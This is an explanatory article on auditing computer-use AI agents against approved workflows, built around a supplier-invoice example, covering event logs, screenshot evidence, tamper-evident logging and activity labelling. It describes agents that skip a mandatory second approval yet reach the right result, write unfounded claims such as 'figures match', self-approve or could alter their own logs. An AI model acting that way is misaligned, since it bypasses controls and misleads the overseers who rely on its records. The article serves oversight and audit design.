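# Auditing Computer-Use Agents Against Approved Workflows

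## What an audit of a computer-use agent compares

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A company might use one to pay supplier invoices, a task that usually has a set procedure. An audit compares a record of what the agent did with the procedure it should have followed. Whether the money reached the right account is a separate question, but it is easier to check, so people tend to check that instead of whether the agent followed the procedure.

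### The agent's loop and the approved workflow

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes the loop through which its Claude models control a desktop. The model sends a request, such as a left click at certain pixel coordinates, to a program that the developer runs. That program performs the click, typically on a virtual machine, and returns the outcome, often with a new screenshot. The model examines the outcome and sends its next request. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the loop reaches the developer's limit on rounds. Claude can choose from 17 operations, including typing, scrolling, waiting and zooming in on small text. None of them is specific to a business task. To post a payment, for example, Claude requests a click at the button's location on the screen.

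*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes the loop as a recurrence. If sₜ is the state of the computer and aₜ is the agent's action, the next state is sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), where T stands for whatever the software does in response to the action. The agent then receives yₜ = Screenshot(sₜ₊₁) and draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on yₜ and the context so far. The agent therefore sees only a picture of the state. An agent that types shell commands gets back text and an exit code that unambiguously signals success or failure, but an agent that works through the screen has to work out from pixels whether a payment went through. It does not always check. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had succeeded. The model can also send a short batch of actions, so a click, some typing and a confirmation may all happen before the next screenshot.

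The approved workflow is the set of steps the organisation has authorised for the task, including their order and the conditions that make a step compulsory. It may exist as a manual or a diagram, and parts of it may be known only to experienced staff. According to *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026), professional computer work often depends on standard operating procedures, software conventions and unwritten expert knowledge that general benchmarks do not fully capture, so the system it describes starts from recordings of an expert doing the job. *Auditing 2.0*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, distinguishes *de jure* models, which set out a required way of working, from *de facto* models, which describe how the work is actually done. The approved workflow is de jure even if every employee ignores it, while a recording of an expert remains de facto until somebody with authority adopts it.

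Suppose the company's approved workflow for a supplier invoice has five activities, in this order:

- A: open the invoice
- B: match it to the purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price
- C: obtain a second approval, compulsory for invoices above €10,000
- D: post the payment
- E: file the record

An approved workflow for paying invoices has five steps, A, B, C, D and E, in that order. Step B matches the invoice to the purchase order, C obtains a second approval, and D makes the payment. An agent receives an invoice for €14,000 and performs A, D, B, E. It pays the right supplier the right amount, but it pays before matching the invoice to the purchase order and never obtains the second approval.

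The number of faults depends on the invoice amount. For an invoice of €9,000, the workflow allows A, B, D, E. The agent performed the same four activities, so the only fault would be their order. At €14,000, C is also compulsory, so omitting it is a second fault. An auditor who has the sequence of activities but not the amount cannot tell whether C was compulsory.

### From clicks to an event log

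The agent's session produces a screen-state trace, the time-ordered record of its screenshots and input actions. Each item in the trace is an event, such as one click with its timestamp and the screenshots around it. An activity is a named step at the procedure's level of detail, such as "post payment", and may take a dozen events to complete. A case is one instance of the procedure, which here means handling one invoice. An event log is a table in which each row has a case, an activity and a time. The log below has five rows, and its illustrative times mark when each activity starts.

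| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1041 | A: open invoice | 10:02 |
| Invoice 1041 | D: post payment | 10:05 |
| Invoice 1042 | A: open invoice | 10:06 |
| Invoice 1041 | B: match to purchase order | 10:08 |
| Invoice 1041 | E: file the record | 10:09 |

The rows for invoice 1041, the one for €14,000, give the sequence A, D, B, E. Without the case column, an auditor would see A, D, A, B, E and might conclude that the agent had opened the same invoice twice. Many logs have further columns, such as the amount or the person who performed the step. The performer matters for C because if the agent clicks the approval button under its own account, the log will contain a C but no one else will have reviewed the payment.

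These definitions follow standard usage with one difference. In the terminology of *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025), an event already includes its activity, case and time. That is a fair assumption for business software that logs each transaction under its name. It also more or less holds for AI agents that call software functions directly. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks such agents against procedural rules, using records in which every step has a tool name and arguments. But a click at pixel 640, 60 doesn't identify an activity or an invoice. A person or program has to supply both before the click can be compared with the workflow, and much of the difficulty specific to auditing computer-use agents comes from this missing information.

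### Result, procedure and design

An auditor can ask whether the result was right, whether the agent followed the procedure, and whether the procedure was any good. The answers are largely independent. For example, an agent can perform every step in order and still mistype an amount.

Agent benchmarks have mostly tested the result. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, uses scripts to check the files and application states that the agent leaves behind, and WebArena does something similar for websites. Even checking the result takes care. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on 28 workflows in legacy and legacy-like Windows business applications, warns that a nominally successful attempt can leave invalid records in the system. But even a thorough inspection of the final state could pass the €14,000 payment. An inspector who thought to look would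 find no second approval on file, but would also find the invoice matched, paid and filed. Unless the software keeps the times, nothing would show that the invoice was matched last.

Whether the agent followed the procedure depends on the steps it took. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about computer code, with identical prompts and answers. In one run the agent searches the code and reads a file before it answers, while in the other it answers from memory. A grader who sees only the answers cannot tell the runs apart, and the answer from memory will fail as soon as the code differs from what the model remembers. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) has a smaller example, in which an agent had to use a calculator tool but instead added 248 and 259 correctly in its own text.

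Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for this kind of run, in which the agent reaches the correct end state but violates a mandatory constraint. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome broke at least one procedural rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case similar to the invoice case, in which a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment and the payment tool shows that one is missing.

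Skipping the second approval matters even though this payment was correct and nobody lost anything, because the company added that approval to catch incorrect invoices, and an agent that skips it will pay those too. Financial auditors reason in the same way. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal control over its financial reporting, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has actually occurred.

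Under the same standard, a control can count as effective without operating flawlessly every time. Some departures from a workflow also carry no risk. An agent that obtains the second approval twice has departed from the sequence A, B, C, D, E, but few auditors would be concerned. "Deviation" is therefore best used for any difference between a recorded case and the approved workflow, harmful or not.

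An agent can also complete the steps in order without following the procedure. Cao and colleagues point out that an action log can show that an agent used the right tools in the right sequence without showing whether it applied the right policy or reported the data correctly. In the invoice case, an agent could tick the box marked "matched" without comparing any figures, and the log would still record the matching step. How much of this an audit can catch depends on how much of the screen the recording preserves and how closely someone reviews it.

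*AS 2201* separates the quality of a procedure from compliance with it by requiring two tests. In a test of design effectiveness, the auditor asks whether a control would prevent or detect the errors that matter if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. In a test of operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. Comparing a run with the approved workflow is part of the second test only.

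Suppose the supplier splits the €14,000 bill into two invoices of €7,000. The agent performs A, B, D, E on each, the company pays €14,000 with no second approval, and the comparison finds no deviation. That result is correct, because the agent followed the workflow. The flaw is in the €10,000 rule, and the people who wrote it have to fix it. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that an organisation may also adopt a new workflow when staff find a better way of working than the official one.

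### Process mining and the stages of an audit

The methods for comparing a log with a procedure come from process mining, which extracts knowledge about processes from the event logs of information systems. The field took shape around 2000, much of it at Eindhoven University of Technology. *Process Mining and Security*, by van der Aalst and de Medeiros, was an early proposal to apply it to audit trails, the records that systems keep of what their users do, for purposes from intrusion detection to fraud prevention. In the paper's web shop example, an algorithm builds a model of normal behaviour from four acceptable customer sessions, and two new sessions are replayed against it. One passes, although its sequence was not among the original four. The other lacks the step "Provide Password", and the replay gets stuck at that point. The missing password step is the same kind of deviation as the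 missing approval in the invoice case. *Auditing 2.0* later extended the idea to business audits in general, arguing that auditors who had traditionally checked samples, often on paper, could now check every case.

For a computer-use agent the audit runs through the following stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the run | The agent's session at the computer | A screen-state trace |
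| Naming the activities | The screen-state trace | A list of activities with their times |
| Separating the tasks | That list | An event log, with a case for every row |
| Modelling the procedure | The approved workflow, or logs of earlier runs | A process model: a formal description of which sequences of activities are allowed or usual |
| Comparing the two | The event log and the process model | The deviations, and a score for how well log and model agree |
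| Handling uncertain labels | Rival labels for the same stretch of screen, and the process model | A verdict that reflects how much depends on the doubtful labels |

Process miners call the comparison conformance checking, and Rehse and colleagues observe that all its techniques need a log and a model. Building the model from logs of earlier runs instead of a written procedure is called process discovery. Such a model is de facto, meaning that it describes what happened in those runs, so agreement with it shows only that a new run resembles them.

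Recording deserves more suspicion than its position at the top of the table suggests. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi argue in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* that event logs are especially valuable because a system records them automatically and independently of the person being audited. A computer-use agent's log can meet that condition, because the program that carries out the clicks can keep it without the model's help. The log is no longer independent if the agent can access the folder where it is stored.

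Some audits skip some of these stages. Cao and colleagues, whose agents called tools by name, gave a language model the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and had it judge compliance directly. The staged route takes more labour, but it leaves intermediate products that a person can inspect. Mistakes do occur between the stages, and they can cause a false alarm, where the audit flags a run that followed the procedure, or a missed violation, where it passes a run that did not. Suppose another agent handles a €14,000 invoice, clicks "request approval" and posts the payment without waiting for an answer. If the labelling stage records that click as the approval itself, the event log will read A, B, C, D, E, and the audit will pass the run even though nobody approved the payment.

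## What a screen-state trace records and omits

A computer-use agent's session can leave five kinds of evidence: screenshots, input actions, a description of the interface's structure, the business software's logs, and the agent's written reasoning. An auditor can tell an approval from a request for approval if the recording includes the screen showing the approver's name, but would have to guess from the clicks alone.

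### Sources of evidence

Screenshots cover the widest range of software, because even an old application has to draw its windows on the screen. A screenshot of the payment form preserves the amount, the supplier and the greyed-out "Post payment" button. But it is a grid of pixels, so a person or program has to interpret it and may misread it.

The record of input actions gives the exact time and coordinates of each click and every character typed. It does not show what was under the pointer, which could have been a button, empty space or a dialog that had just appeared.

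A recorder can often answer that question from the interface's structure. Many desktop applications supply an accessibility tree, a list of their buttons, fields and labels meant for screen readers, and web pages have a similar tree, the document object model or DOM. With either tree, the recorder can note that the click landed on "Post payment". Some older applications supply a poor tree or none, and even in a modern browser the DOM covers only the page. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing OS Level Actions in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* lists native dialogs, security prompts and context menus among the things the operating system draws outside the DOM. A recording of the page structure will therefore miss a payment confirmation made in a native dialog.

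The accounting server's log is the best evidence that a payment took place, since the server writes the entry when it posts the payment, whatever the screen displays. But logs from enterprise systems such as SAP capture main tasks like creating an order, not how employees perform them, as Abb and Rehse point out in *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (2022). The server's log would include the €14,000 payment but not whether the agent had looked at the purchase order. If the agent works under an employee's login, the log will also list the employee as the payer.

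The agent's written reasoning can help explain an action. Suppose the agent writes that the invoice is under the limit and needs no second approval, but the screenshot shows €14,000. The auditor would suspect that the agent misread the amount rather than ignored the rule. But the model generates this text the same way it generates its actions, and nothing in the loop checks one against the other, so an agent can write "figures match" without having opened the purchase order. The auditor can use the reasoning as a lead but has to check it against the other evidence.

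### The fields of an event

Recording tools differ in what they write down for each click. Abb and Rehse compared 12 approaches from the research literature and found a timestamp in all of them, but the typed input in only about half. They propose a common data model with nine components:

- **Action:** what the user does, with an action type such as "left click"
- **Target object:** the thing on which the user performs the action
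- **Activity:** the combination of action and target object, with a name, a timestamp and, where relevant, an input value
- **UI element:** a single button, text box or similar item, with its current state
- **UI group:** a set of elements, such as a form
- **Application:** the program that contains them
- **System:** the computer on which the program runs
- **User:** whoever initiates the action, which may be a program
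- **Task:** the higher-level piece of work to which the action belongs

The target object is always an element, a group, an application or a system. Only the activity and its name are required. "Activity" here means a single interaction, which is narrower than its meaning in the approved workflow. A workflow step such as "post payment" belongs in the task component.

The usual file format for event logs is XES (eXtensible Event Stream), an IEEE standard since 2016. An XES file contains a log made up of traces, and each trace contains the events of one case. The standard prescribes few attributes and leaves the rest to extensions. The process-mining company Fluxicon (2010) describes four extensions, which cover names, times, the stage an activity has reached, and the person or role responsible. In the software library wasm4pm-compat, the corresponding keys are `concept:name`, `time:timestamp`,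 `lifecycle:transition` and `org:resource`. Abb and Rehse add their own components as another extension.

The table below shows the click that posts the payment for invoice 1041, with illustrative values. Neither format includes the last two rows, but an auditor of a computer-use agent would want them.

| Field | Value | XES key or model component |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Invoice 1041 | `concept:name` of the trace |
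| Event name | Left click "Post payment" | `concept:name` of the event |
| Time | 2026-12-01, 10:05:48 | `time:timestamp` |
| Stage | Complete | `lifecycle:transition` |
| Performer | ap-agent-01 | `org:resource`; user |
| Action type | Left click | Action |
| Element | "Post payment" button | UI element (the target object) |
| Current state | Enabled | UI element |
| Group | Payment form | UI group |
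| Program | Accounts-payable client | Application |
| Computer | Virtual machine 7 | System |
| Input value | None | Activity |
| Workflow step | D: post payment | Task |
| Coordinates | 640, 60 | Added |
| Screenshots | No. 212 before, no. 213 after | Added |

A recorder can fill in most of these rows at the moment of the click, but the case and the workflow step are harder to record. In the commercial tools that Abb and Rehse examined, people added the case label by hand.

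The stage field would help identify the agent that requested an approval and did not wait for it. If the log records the request as the start of activity C and the approver's decision as its completion, that run will have a start for C but no completion. A log with a single entry for C cannot distinguish a requested approval from a completed one.

Some recorders also simplify events as they collect them, which can destroy evidence. In Abb and Rehse's worked example, the recorder treats a login as one event and reads the text fields only when the user presses the button, so mistyped passwords do not clutter the log. That suits their purpose of automating a routine, but an auditor would want to know about three failed attempts to log in as the approver.

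### Gaps in the recording

If a recorder takes a screenshot before and after every action, it could miss a warning that no second approval is on file, because the warning could appear and fade between two screenshots. This is more likely if the agent sends several actions as a batch. Video would miss less, but it would require more storage and produce more material to review.

A screenshot also omits content outside the visible area. If a purchase order has 40 lines and the window fits 15, the screenshot does not show the other 25. If the agent never scrolled, an auditor can conclude that it did not read those lines on the screen, though it could have obtained them another way, such as by downloading a file.

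Many effects of a click never appear on screen. After the agent posts the payment, the server may update the ledger, email the supplier and schedule a bank transfer, while the window displays only "Done". Some of the agent's actions don't appear on screen either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that combined a visual browser with a terminal for running code and direct connections to services such as Google Drive. An agent with tools like these could set an invoice to "approved" by sending a request directly to the accounting system's programming interface (API). The browser screenshots would then show the invoice as unapproved and later as approved, but not the request that changed it.

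Recorders also fail or stop. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a hosted browser for agents. According to its *Troubleshoot AgentCore Browser*, session replay does not work in new browser windows or contexts that the customer's automation code opens, and a session of only a few seconds may leave no recording. Other gaps are deliberate. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says the service took no screenshots while a user controlled the browser. This protected passwords but also left out anything else the user did there. OpenAI also warns that in its current cloud browser, the final screenshot can occasionally be blank even though the task succeeded.

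A recorder should log its own starts, stops and errors. Otherwise, an auditor cannot tell whether a three-minute gap in the trace means that the agent did nothing or that the recorder was not working.

### Who keeps the log

An agent that can run commands on the machine where the log is stored could damage the log just by following an instruction to free up disk space. The recorder should therefore run outside the agent's virtual machine and write to storage for which the agent has no password or key. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* adds that logs kept for compliance should be immutable, meaning that people can add information but not change what is already there.

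How well Amazon's browser protects its recordings depends heavily on permissions. According to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*, the service writes recordings to the customer's own storage under a role that the customer sets up. The sample role can read and write files but cannot delete them. It can still overwrite a recording by saving a new file under the same name, unless the customer has turned on versioning. If the customer gives the agent's own code the same role, that code has the same access to the recordings as the service that writes them.

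Hash chaining makes later edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and a small change to the text almost always produces a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. In a toy example, activities A to E have the numbers 1 to 5, h₀ is 0, and H(h, e) is the remainder when 7h + e is divided by 101.

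| Log | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, B, E, as recorded | 1 | 11 | 79 | 53 |
| A, B, D, E, after a later edit | 1 | 9 | 67 | 70 |
| A, B, E, because D never reached the recorder | 1 | 9 | 68 | – |

Suppose the auditor received the final fingerprint, 53, when the run ended. Somebody later swaps B and D so that the payment appears to follow the matching. The auditor recalculates the chain, gets 70 and knows the log has changed. The auditor needs a separate copy of the final fingerprint because a person who can edit the log can also recalculate every fingerprint in it. With this toy formula, a forger could easily find another log that ends in 53. Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, whose designers aimed to make such a match infeasible to find.

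The missing payment in the last row goes undetected. The recorder built its chain from A, B and E, so the auditor received 68 at the end of the run, and recalculating gives 68 again. A hash chain protects recorded entries but contains no information about events that were never recorded. If the program that performs the clicks numbers them before sending them to the recorder, a jump from 2 to 4 reveals a lost entry. But a payment that the agent makes through another program never gets a number. To find it, the auditor has to check an independent record, such as the accounting server's list of payments, for payments with no matching click.

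### What deployed products log

Of the products with documented logs, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, comes closest to recording a full screen-state trace. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, its log records the type, coordinates and time of each action, a screenshot for each step, the websites and applications visited, and the credentials used. The detailed log is on by default and is kept for seven days unless an administrator extends that period or chooses to keep the logs forever. Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* states that only the agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages in the agent's history, which may be a problem for an outside auditor.

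Amazon's browser records sessions for replay only if the customer turns recording on. It then collects changes to the page structure, clicks, scrolls, form entries, error messages and network requests. The network requests are valuable because they can include effects the page never displays.

Claude Cowork is an agent from Anthropic whose sessions can run on a user's own computer. Companies can export its events to their own monitoring system. These events include whether the user approved or rejected each tool action, or whether Anthropic's software started it automatically under existing permissions. By default, current versions export only metadata. To see the arguments of a tool call, such as a shell command or a file path, a company has to change a setting on each user's device. By default, the exporter also creates the log on the same computer where the agent works. Anthropic notes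 that event numbers start again when a paused session resumes, so a repeated number is not a sign of tampering. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a separate beta service that provides a transcript from Anthropic's servers with prompts, responses and tool calls. The announcement does not mention screenshots.

OpenAI's logs have given auditors less evidence of the steps an agent took. For ChatGPT agent, now retired, the compliance logs included conversations but not individual actions on the virtual computer. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work*, a security vendor's guide to the agent's successor, reports that the compliance logs still lack files, actions and tool calls. The guide therefore treats the logs of connected business systems as mandatory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* states that the company's Atlas browser,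 which includes an agent, sends no compliance logs. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes logged events as immutable and append-only, with retention for 30 days, but these protections are of little use for auditing clicks that the logs omit.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. The Act sets out specific minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute observes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so a provider could not look up in it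 whether screenshots are needed.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amending law postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

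An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk. For high-risk systems, *Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, subject to data protection law, so a seven-day default would be far too short.

### Personal data and the cost of hiding it

Screenshots capture whatever is on the screen. When an agent pays an invoice, that may include a sole trader's bank details, an employee's name or a private message in a notification. Typed input is just as sensitive. The sample log that Abb and Rehse print to illustrate their model contains a username and password in plain text.

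Organisations can record less, but they should check what each setting leaves out. For example, Copilot Studio can omit screenshots from its detailed log, but Microsoft warns that the agent's transcripts will still contain them.

Redaction can remove facts that an audit needs. If the company blacks out the amount and the names on invoice 1041, the auditor cannot tell whether activity C was compulsory or whether different people approved and paid the invoice. The company can instead replace each name with a consistent code and each amount with a band, such as "above €10,000". The auditor can then test both rules, but cannot check whether the invoice and the purchase order agree to the cent, and has to trust whoever assigned the codes and bands.

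Encryption can also limit what people see. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (Rodríguez-Flores, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data, to compare a case with a process model. The owners of the case and the model never see each other's data. On a laptop, a case with nine events took 1.12 minutes on average, so a thousand such cases would take almost 19 hours.

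The method can also miss a skipped approval, because it can set aside a recorded event that does not fit the model but cannot yet insert a step that the model requires and the record lacks. For example, if the model allows only A, B, C, D, E and the record contains A, D, B, E, the method would work backwards, match E and D, and set aside B and A as surplus. The missing approval, C, would not appear in the result. Because the method compares named activities, a person or program must first read the unencrypted screenshots to name them.

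## Turning screenshots into named activities

An event log needs the entry "D: post payment", but the recording of the agent's session contains a left click at pixel 640, 60. Those coordinates don't identify the activity without a record of what was on the screen. If a supplier's email had been open in front of the accounting window, the same click might have archived the email. The button's coordinates can also change. If the screen resolution changes from 1920 × 1080 to 1600 × 900 and the whole picture shrinks with it, "Post payment" moves to about 533, 50. In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) describe a system that replays an agent's recorded actions. They changed the resolution in this way between recording and replay so that the system could not succeed by reusing old coordinates.

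A button's name helps identify the activity, but a button named "Confirm" may approve an invoice in one dialog and delete it in another. Most activities also take several events. To match an invoice to its purchase order, an agent might open the order, scroll through its lines, return to the invoice and tick a box. An agent may also perform several activities on one screen, such as opening the invoice, ticking "matched" and posting the payment. A table that assigned one activity to each click or screen would therefore fail. Process miners use the term "event abstraction" for turning low-level events into activities.

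### From two screenshots to a label

Suppose the recording of invoice 1041 contains these four events, with illustrative times and coordinates:

| Time | Recorded action | Change between the screenshots before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05:31 | Click at 212, 60 | The payment form opens |
| 10:05:37 | Click at 480, 310 | A cursor appears in the amount field |
| 10:05:41 | Type "14000" | The field shows €14,000 |
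| 10:05:48 | Click at 640, 60 | The word "Done" replaces the form |

The third column comes from comparing each pair of screenshots and stating what changed. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this grounding in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, and use it as the first stage of a method for finding the tasks in a recording. For each event, they give the two screenshots and the recorded action to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. The model describes what the user did, the item they acted on and the application they used, and transcribes the visible text. It is allowed to use the later screenshot to identify what changed, but not to infer what the user intended.

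That restriction matters for an audit. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turns screen recordings into training data for agents and has a model write a "thought" for each action as well as a description. A plausible thought may be useful for training, but in an audit, a generated thought such as "I checked that the figures match" would be made-up evidence.

The next step is to group the events that together produce one change. In the table, the first three events prepare a payment and the last one makes it. If the agent had closed the form at 10:05:48 instead, the same three events would belong to an abandoned payment, and nobody could have known that at 10:05:41. Only later events confirm that a change is complete, so Jiang and colleagues have a language model work backwards through the events. The model then works forwards through the resulting groups and combines them into activities, because the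 preceding context shows when the user took up a new goal.

Finally, the labeller names the group. With a fixed list, it must choose one of the workflow's activities, A to E, so the result can go straight into the comparison. An open vocabulary lets the labeller write its own description, so the same step might appear as "post payment" in one run and "pay supplier" in another, and somebody has to map both to D.

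But a fixed list leaves out steps that the workflow does not mention. If the agent changes the supplier's bank details before paying, a labeller restricted to A to E must either mislabel that step or omit it, even though the auditor would probably most want to see it. It is safer to add "other" and "unclear" to the list and to keep a free-text description beside every label.

### Hand-written patterns

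The oldest way to assign labels is to write rules. *Log2Plan* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns over mouse, keyboard and window events to recognise 19 types of operation, such as "Text Input", "Open", "Save" and "Login". A click followed by typing and Enter counts as "Text Input" if the click landed in a text field, but as "Open" if it landed in a search bar. The other two patterns for "Open" are a double-click on the target and the Windows key followed by the target's name and Enter.

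Rules like these are easy to audit because readers can see why a group of events received its label, and the same events always get the same label. But whoever writes the rules must anticipate every way to perform an operation. The published table of patterns lists only Ctrl+S for "Save", so a click on a "Save" button would count as an ordinary "Click".

The 19 types are also lower-level than the steps of a workflow. Clicking "Approve" and clicking "Reject" are both a "Click", with different objects. Lee and colleagues use GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to group the operations into tasks and name them. Their evaluation measures how well an agent completes new tasks using these records, not how often the names are right. They acknowledge that the system identifies interface elements only by their text labels, so elements with ambiguous names are hard to distinguish.

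An auditor could write patterns directly for the five invoice activities, such as a click on "Post payment" in the payment form followed by a new payment reference. This may well be the best method for one stable application with a good accessibility tree, but it is less attractive when the agent works across a dozen programs that change every month.

Without an input log, actions can be inferred from patterns in the pixels. *Read It, Don't Watch It* (2023) compares consecutive frames of a recording. A sudden large drop in similarity suggests a tap that opened a new screen, while repeated drops and rises suggest typing.

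### Classifiers trained on video

*Shedding Light on Blind Spots* (Kratsch, König and Röglinger, 2022) proposes a three-layer reference architecture, or general blueprint, for turning video into event logs. The data preprocessor splits the video into frames and standardises their rate and resolution. The information extractor recognises objects, people and activities in those frames. The event processor filters out irrelevant detections, combines the rest into activities and exports an event log in the XES format.

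Their prototype learned to recognise nine activities, such as "pour", "flip" and "fold", from videos of people making crêpes. The researchers used 41 crêpes for training and 12 for the test. In the test, the prototype labelled 92 activities correctly, missed 25, gave 7 the wrong name and reported 8 that did not happen. It was best at steps with a conspicuous object, such as stirring with a wooden spoon. On a screen, opening a full-window form is similarly conspicuous, but ticking "matched" may change only a few dozen pixels.

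Kratsch and colleagues also had a class called "undefined" for anything unrelated to the recipe, such as a waiter cleaning, and removed those entries before the analysis. In an invoice audit, the same step could remove a change of bank details.

This kind of training requires many labelled examples. Pegoraro, Seng and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Workflow*, present SnapLog, a system that can learn new activities from a few. It works in five steps:

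1. An image model converts each frame into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for frames that look alike.
2. SnapLog calculates the distance between every pair of frames. For frames with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, the distance is dᵢⱼ = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖), which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. It adds each frame's position in the video, so that frames close together in time are more likely to end up in the same group.
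3. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts the frames into seven clusters. Consecutive frames in the same cluster form a segment.
4. SnapLog merges any segment shorter than a chosen minimum into a neighbouring one, preferring the neighbour that looks more similar.
5. A video classifier gives every possible activity a probability for each segment.

SnapLog then writes the most probable activity to the event log with the segment's start and end times. It can also keep the probabilities for a later stage of the audit.

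SnapLog's test videos show physical kitchen work rather than computer screens. One set shows people baking brownies, and the other shows people cleaning kitchens in ten environments.

| | Brownie baking | Kitchen cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 16 | 24 |
| Segments | 182 | 294 |
| Average segments per activity | 11 | 7 |
| Segmentation accuracy, by frame | 74.3% | 67.7% |
| Most probable label is correct | 67.1% | 63.8% |
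| Correct label is among the three most probable | 90.1% | 85.4% |

These results are respectable for so few examples, but about a third of the labels are wrong, so most five-step invoice runs would contain at least one error. The correct label is usually among the top three, so a person could choose it from a short list.

SnapLog may also work less well on screens. Its classifier takes clips at 112 × 112 pixels, which would make desktop text illegible, and text is often all that distinguishes two forms. Step 4 could also merge a one-second click on "Approve" into a longer activity. However, a computer-use agent's log already gives the exact time of each action, so the labeller would not have to find the boundaries from the screenshots alone.

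### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can read the text on a form and needs no training examples of the particular workflow. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 25 recordings of people doing short spreadsheet tasks. The model saw one frame every five seconds and had no input log. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of reported actions that were right with the share of real actions that the model found, was 90.5%.

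The model's performance varied widely between actions. It missed bold text in 58.3% of the sessions where somebody had applied it, a changed font colour in 35.7%, and a renamed sheet in 5.0%. Many of its errors involved small changes on the screen or actions that happened between frames. In a pilot test, sampling a frame every second made the model report the same action repeatedly, while sampling every ten seconds skipped brief pop-up messages. A recorder that takes a screenshot before and after each action avoids most of this trade-off.

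The input log also records the type of each action, so an auditor doesn't have to infer it from screenshots. *Sharingan* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could recover actions from desktop videos. On realistic recordings, GPT-4o found 82% of the actions when only the type had to be right, such as a click or a scroll, and 53% when the target and the application also had to match. *ViBR* (2026), which replays software bugs from video reports, identified the type correctly for 88% of taps, 93% of scrolls and all text input. The auditor still has to work out what each action was for, which is harder. Current models are stronger than those Chen and colleagues tested and would probably be better at identifying both the type and the purpose of an action.

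Chen and colleagues used software that detects differences between frames to show the model which parts of the screen had changed, but this often made the results worse. For example, the model could report a scroll when a scroll bar had merely appeared or disappeared. An auditor can reject that report if the input log contains no scroll.

Zhao and colleagues give the model a narrower task. Before each action, EchoPath's planning model writes down what the next screenshot should show if the action works. The system takes a screenshot, performs the action, waits briefly for the screen to settle and takes another. A second prompt, the step verifier, has a model compare the two screenshots and choose one of four outcomes:

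- **Succeeded:** the expected result is visible, or other evidence proves it.
- **Progressed:** the screen has moved towards the expected result but does not yet show it.
- **Pending:** the operation still seems to be settling, with no clear obstacle.
- **Blocked:** the screen has not changed, the wrong window is in the way, or an error prevents progress.

An auditor could use these outcomes to distinguish a request for approval from the approval itself, but only if the expected result is correct. If the planner wrote "request sent", the verifier marks the step as successful as soon as a confirmation appears. If the expected result is "a second person has approved the invoice", the same screenshot shows only progress. The auditor should therefore take the expected result from the approved workflow, not from the agent's own plan. Zhao and colleagues measured how reliably EchoPath replays tasks,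 but not how often the step verifier is right.

### Labelling errors and their causes

The table gives an example of each type of labelling error. The invoice is for €14,000 in every row except the one on wrong order, where it is for €9,000 and needs no second approval.

| Error | What happened | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event | The agent follows the workflow, but the approval appears only briefly, between two screenshots | A, B, D, E | False alarm |
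| Invented event | Nobody approves the invoice, but a notification about another invoice says "approved" | A, B, C, D, E | Missed violation |
| Wrong label | The second reviewer clicks "Reject", which the labeller reads as "Approve", and the agent pays anyway | A, B, C, D, E | Missed violation |
| Wrong order | The agent opens the purchase order, pays, and only then compares the figures | A, B, D, E | Missed violation |
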